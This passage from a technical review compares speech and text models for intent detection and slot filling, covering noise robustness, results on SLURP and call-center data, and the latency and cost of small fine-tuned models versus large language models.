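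Rodrigues and Vas added noise to 120 synthetic recordings and transcribed them. At the highest noise level, Claude's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 92.5%, and the word-count classifier's fell from 92.5% to 80.0%. They did not include RoBERTa, so the test does not show whether Claude is more robust to noise than a good trained model.

A speech language model takes a recording as input rather than a transcript. Choi and colleagues compared such models with a pipeline that transcribes the speech and then passes the text to a language model. They fine-tuned both on the same written requests, without recordings. The table shows their results (in %) on SLURP for models with seven billion parameters. In the last row, background voices are as loud as the speaker.

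| Input | Intents, speech model | Intents, pipeline | Slot F1, speech model | Slot F1, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact transcript | 91.6 | 91.2 | 83.2 | 83.9 |
| Clear speech | 86.0 | 82.0 | 65.1 | 59.8 |
| Loud background voices | 33.3 | 26.1 | 22.4 | 20.7 |

The speech model scored 5.6 points lower on intents and 18.1 points lower on slots when given clear speech instead of exact transcripts. Misspellings in written requests also hurt slots more than intents. The speech model's advantage over the pipeline was less consistent on slots too, and the three-billion-parameter version was slightly behind the pipeline at the higher noise levels. Given one request for "rap music", the speech model chose the right action but gave the genre as "rock", although the pipeline had transcribed the request correctly. A tagger could not make that error because it only labels words in the text.

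Hacioglu and colleagues used call-center conversations to test the effects of new recordings and new slot types. Of the three test sets, the first contains scripted calls like those in training, and the other two contain real calls. Scores are F1 in %, with credit for partial matches.

| System | Scripted calls | Real calls, familiar slots | Real calls, new slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model, exact transcripts | 91.6 | 89.1 | 66.3 |
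| Pipeline | 78.7 | 64.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuned | 86.3 | 75.7 | 56.6 |
| Smaller speech model | 76.8 | 51.4 | 31.2 |

With exact transcripts, moving to real calls made little difference, but new slot types lowered the score by 23 points. Most of that loss was in precision, which fell from 84% to 54%, so the added errors were mostly slots that the model filled but the reference did not contain. Some of those may have been sensible labels that GPT-4o had not chosen. The smaller speech model's score fell about as much with the new recordings as with the new slot types. Qwen2-Audio, which was pretrained on far more speech, did better than the pipeline on all three sets.

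Two other studies tried to improve speech models on unfamiliar tasks or complex requests. Agrawal and Ganapathy (2025), in *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned models with randomized class labels, which presumably makes them rely on the prompt rather than on memorized label names. This significantly improved results on a task the models hadn't been trained on. Hacioglu, Manjunath and Stolcke (2025), in *Slot Filling as a Reasoning Task for SpeechLLMs*, trained models to work through intermediate steps. Slot filling improved, but a language model built for math and code reasoning could be a worse starting point than an ordinary one.

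### Cost and speed

Small trained models are much faster than large language models. Rodrigues and Vas measured a median of 2.4 milliseconds per request for RoBERTa on local hardware and 981 for Claude over the internet, about 400 times as long. Claude cost $0.25 per 1,000 requests. Rodrigues and Vas count RoBERTa's cost per request as zero, which leaves out the computer and the labeling of its training data. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), fine-tuned BERT-style models were also much faster and cheaper than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they matched or beat them at classifying reviews, news and encyclopedia entries.

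A company can reduce the delay by running a language model itself. In the test of 41 models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 20.8 milliseconds per request on one graphics processor. Writing out slots takes longer than naming an intent, and the systems of Choi and colleagues needed about 0.9 to 1.3 seconds per spoken request. The method can affect the delay as much as the model does. Sijan and colleagues queried their generative models 40 times per sentence, once for each event type.

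The main drawback of a small model is its need for labeled data. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuned models needed an average of about 100 labeled examples to match prompted language models, though some two-class tasks required thousands. It also describes a compromise in which a small classifier handles most requests and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. The combined system came within about 2% of the language model's accuracy with half the delay.

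Like the paraphrasing method of Ray and colleagues, this compromise cannot help when the small model is confident but wrong.
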